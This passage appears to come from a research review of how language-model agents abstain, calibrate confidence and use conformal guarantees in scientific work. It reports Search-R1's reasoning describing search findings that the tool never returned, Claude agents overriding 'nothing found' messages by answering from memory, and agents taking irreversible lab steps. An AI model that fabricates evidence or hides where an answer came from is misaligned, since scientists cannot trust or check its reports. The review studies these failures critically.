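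In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses points if this confidence differs from its first. When the answer is wrong, it loses points if it was confident in its reasoning. The table compares the methods on the kind of task used in training and on other kinds. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training task and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
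|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damani, multi-article questions** | | | | | |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Damani, mathematics** | | | | | |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| **Lee and Lee, mathematics (Qwen3-8B)** | | | | | |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
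| With Brier term | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The Brier term lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on familiar tasks and greatly improves calibration. Calibration also improves somewhat on new tasks, but an error of about 0.2 is still large. These models answer every question, so their coverage stays at 100% until someone applies a confidence cut-off. Users can therefore set their own cut-offs for the same model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent has one level of caution trained into it.

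Prompting a model to analyze its uncertainty is much less effective than training it to do so. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

RL-ARC's lower calibration error on new tasks may come partly from a built-in bias. Because of its extra terms, stating the true probability no longer gives the best expected score. If those terms have the same weight as the Brier term, a model that is 50% sure does best by stating 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on new tasks, so understating confidence improves their calibration there. This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3-8B, since its confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But for the older Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC on new tasks was only 0.54 despite a calibration error of 0.16, so a confidence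 cut-off would remove right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

### A search tool that can report finding nothing

Most people who use a commercial model cannot retrain it, but they can often change its tools. A search tool normally returns its best matches even when none is relevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what agents do when the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable.

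The researchers gave each agent 557 questions and a search index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question twice, first with the full index and then after the researchers had deleted the articles that held the answer. Because they knew which articles they had deleted, they could make the search tool report a failure exactly when the needed articles were missing.

For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, this message raised average abstention on the unanswerable questions from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence raised abstention only to 32.3%. As with Zhang and Li's "insufficient data" option, these agents abstained much more once the set-up made the problem explicit.

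Other agents barely reacted. Search-R1, whose developers had trained it with a reward for matching the expected answer and no reward for "unknown", still abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of the runs where it received the message and answered wrongly, its reasoning described a finding that the tool never returned. This fits the idea that training on correctness alone discourages abstention, although Search-R1 differs from the other agents in more than its reward.

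Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 increased their abstention rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions without any supporting passage, so overriding the message was sometimes useful, but about 43% of their responses were marked wrong. The system-prompt instruction worked better for these two models, raising abstention to 17.3%. In a literature review, such an agent should at least state that an answer comes from memory, since the reader has no source to check.

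The wording of the message also affected abstention. On one of the two question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained 34% of the time when the tool explained that the index might lack the information, and 70% when the tool also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A mild warning placed above the usual search results had almost no effect.

Real search tools don't flag their own failures. Chandradevan and colleagues built a detector that looks for signs of failure in the search scores, and set it to interrupt at most 5% of answerable questions in a calibration sample. With it, Qwen3-8B still abstained on only 26% of the questions in each of the two unanswerable sets, up from 15% and 12%. A language model that judged the passages caught more failures, but it also rejected the results for about a third of the answerable questions. Even a perfect detector would show only that the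 index lacks an answer, so a scientist would still have to find out whether anyone had published one elsewhere.

### Checking a claim condition by condition

A pipeline can be built so that the language model doesn't decide whether to abstain. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' claim checker, a language model first splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. For the claim that a supplement prevents fractures in older women, one condition might be that the supplement prevents fractures and another that the effect holds in older women.

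A second, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and estimates the probability that the sentence supports or contradicts it. The system keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score for each condition. A condition counts as contradicted if its contradiction score passes a threshold, as supported if only its support score does, and otherwise as lacking evidence. The system refutes a claim if any critical condition is contradicted and endorses it if every critical condition is supported. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information".

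The system then calculates a confidence score and withholds the verdict if the score is too low. The score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition, which is a questionable choice. Suppose the evidence strongly supports the claim that the supplement prevents fractures, but none of it covers older women. The system correctly returns "not enough information", but its high confidence comes from the evidence on fractures, even though the lack of evidence on older women decided the verdict.

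The table gives error rates for some of the six language models the researchers used to split the claims. SciFact contains scientific claims with evidence sentences, and PubMedQA contains medical questions answered yes, no or maybe.

| Test and model | Error at 100% coverage | At 90% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Flan-T5 | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
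| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

In Abdaljalil and colleagues' experiments, withholding the least confident fifth of the verdicts lowered the error rate by about ten percentage points on SciFact but raised it for all six models on PubMedQA. Their conclusion that abstention substantially reduces error at moderate coverage therefore doesn't hold for PubMedQA at that coverage.

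The SciFact result is also weaker than it looks. In a control experiment, the researchers switched off the evidence check, so the system returned "not enough information" for every claim, and it scored 100%. Every claim they scored must therefore have had this label, although SciFact also includes supported and refuted claims. So the full system's accuracy of about 40% is just how often it returned "not enough information". The test can't show whether the system recognises supported or refuted claims.

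Another control experiment casts doubt on the value of splitting claims into conditions. When the system treated each PubMedQA question as a single condition, accuracy rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral Large. The researchers suggest that the undivided version does well because it abstains earlier, but the system answered every question when these accuracies were measured. Although splitting a claim still produces a useful record of which condition lacked evidence, it didn't make the verdicts more reliable in these tests.

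### What a conformal guarantee covers

None of these cut-offs guarantees an error rate. Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on a related quantity, which is how often a set of possible answers leaves out the right one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the method. The method uses past tasks with known answers and gives each a score that is higher when the model put less probability on the right answer. To miss the right answer at most 10% of the time with 99 past tasks, it uses the 90th-lowest score as a threshold. For a new task, it keeps every possible answer whose score is no higher than that threshold.

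The set of answers it keeps then includes the right one with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, although the sets may become too large to be useful. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the past tasks and the new one were equally likely to come in any order.

A simple way for an agent to abstain is to answer only when one option remains, but the 90% guarantee covers all tasks, including those where the agent abstains. Suppose that, on 100 tasks, the method rules out the right answer ten times. If the agent answers only 20 tasks and those include all ten, half its answers are wrong and the guarantee still holds. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is what a scientist reading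 them needs.

Showing that an agent meets a target error rate takes more data than many scientific benchmarks contain. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, an agent must answer at least 59 test tasks without an error, because an agent with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. If it makes any errors, it needs more tasks. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, there may be no confidence cut-off that meets the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies this problem and derives a minimum amount of abstention for any method of this kind.

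### Why long research runs are harder

Exchangeability is plausible for a laboratory that runs the same sequencing analysis every week, but much less so for an agent investigating a new question with a new dataset and perhaps an updated model. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across cases, so an agent could meet a 10% error target overall and still be wrong half the time on rare cell types.

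Splitting a run into steps doesn't solve the shortage of data. A thousand steps from 20 runs are not a thousand independent examples, because each step depends on the agent's earlier output. Lin and colleagues show that accurate confidence at every step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. Treating each complete run as one example avoids this problem but leaves only 20 examples.

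Agents also choose when to stop. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between models, notes that its guarantee holds for a round fixed in advance. An agent that keeps trying analyses until one passes the threshold has more chances to pass by luck, so the original guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues point out that agents also often take steps they can't reverse. An agent that has used the last of a tissue sample on the wrong test can't recover the sample by withholding its report.

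### Training agents to abstain in research

The training results above come from models with at most eight billion parameters, mostly on short questions with known answers. None of these studies trained an agent on long scientific analyses and then measured whether it made fewer confident errors. Reliable rewards are also scarcer in research. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that ran the whole research loop themselves, only one had an external check within the loop that validated its results, and that system predates language-model agents.

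A model trained to abstain may also stop doing so when the set-up changes. Aggarwal's fine-tuned model reliably declined unpredictable questions only when the answer format left it room to reason, and with rigid formats it sometimes declined answerable questions too. Many research pipelines require fixed fields, such as a gene name and a number, so developers should test abstention in the exact format they plan to use.

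The reward could also favour a useful explanation over a bare refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward for unanswerable questions that gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. Developers could create such questions for scientific data the way Zhang and Li did for their tests. But an agent trained on them might learn to spot tampered files instead of questions the data can't answer.
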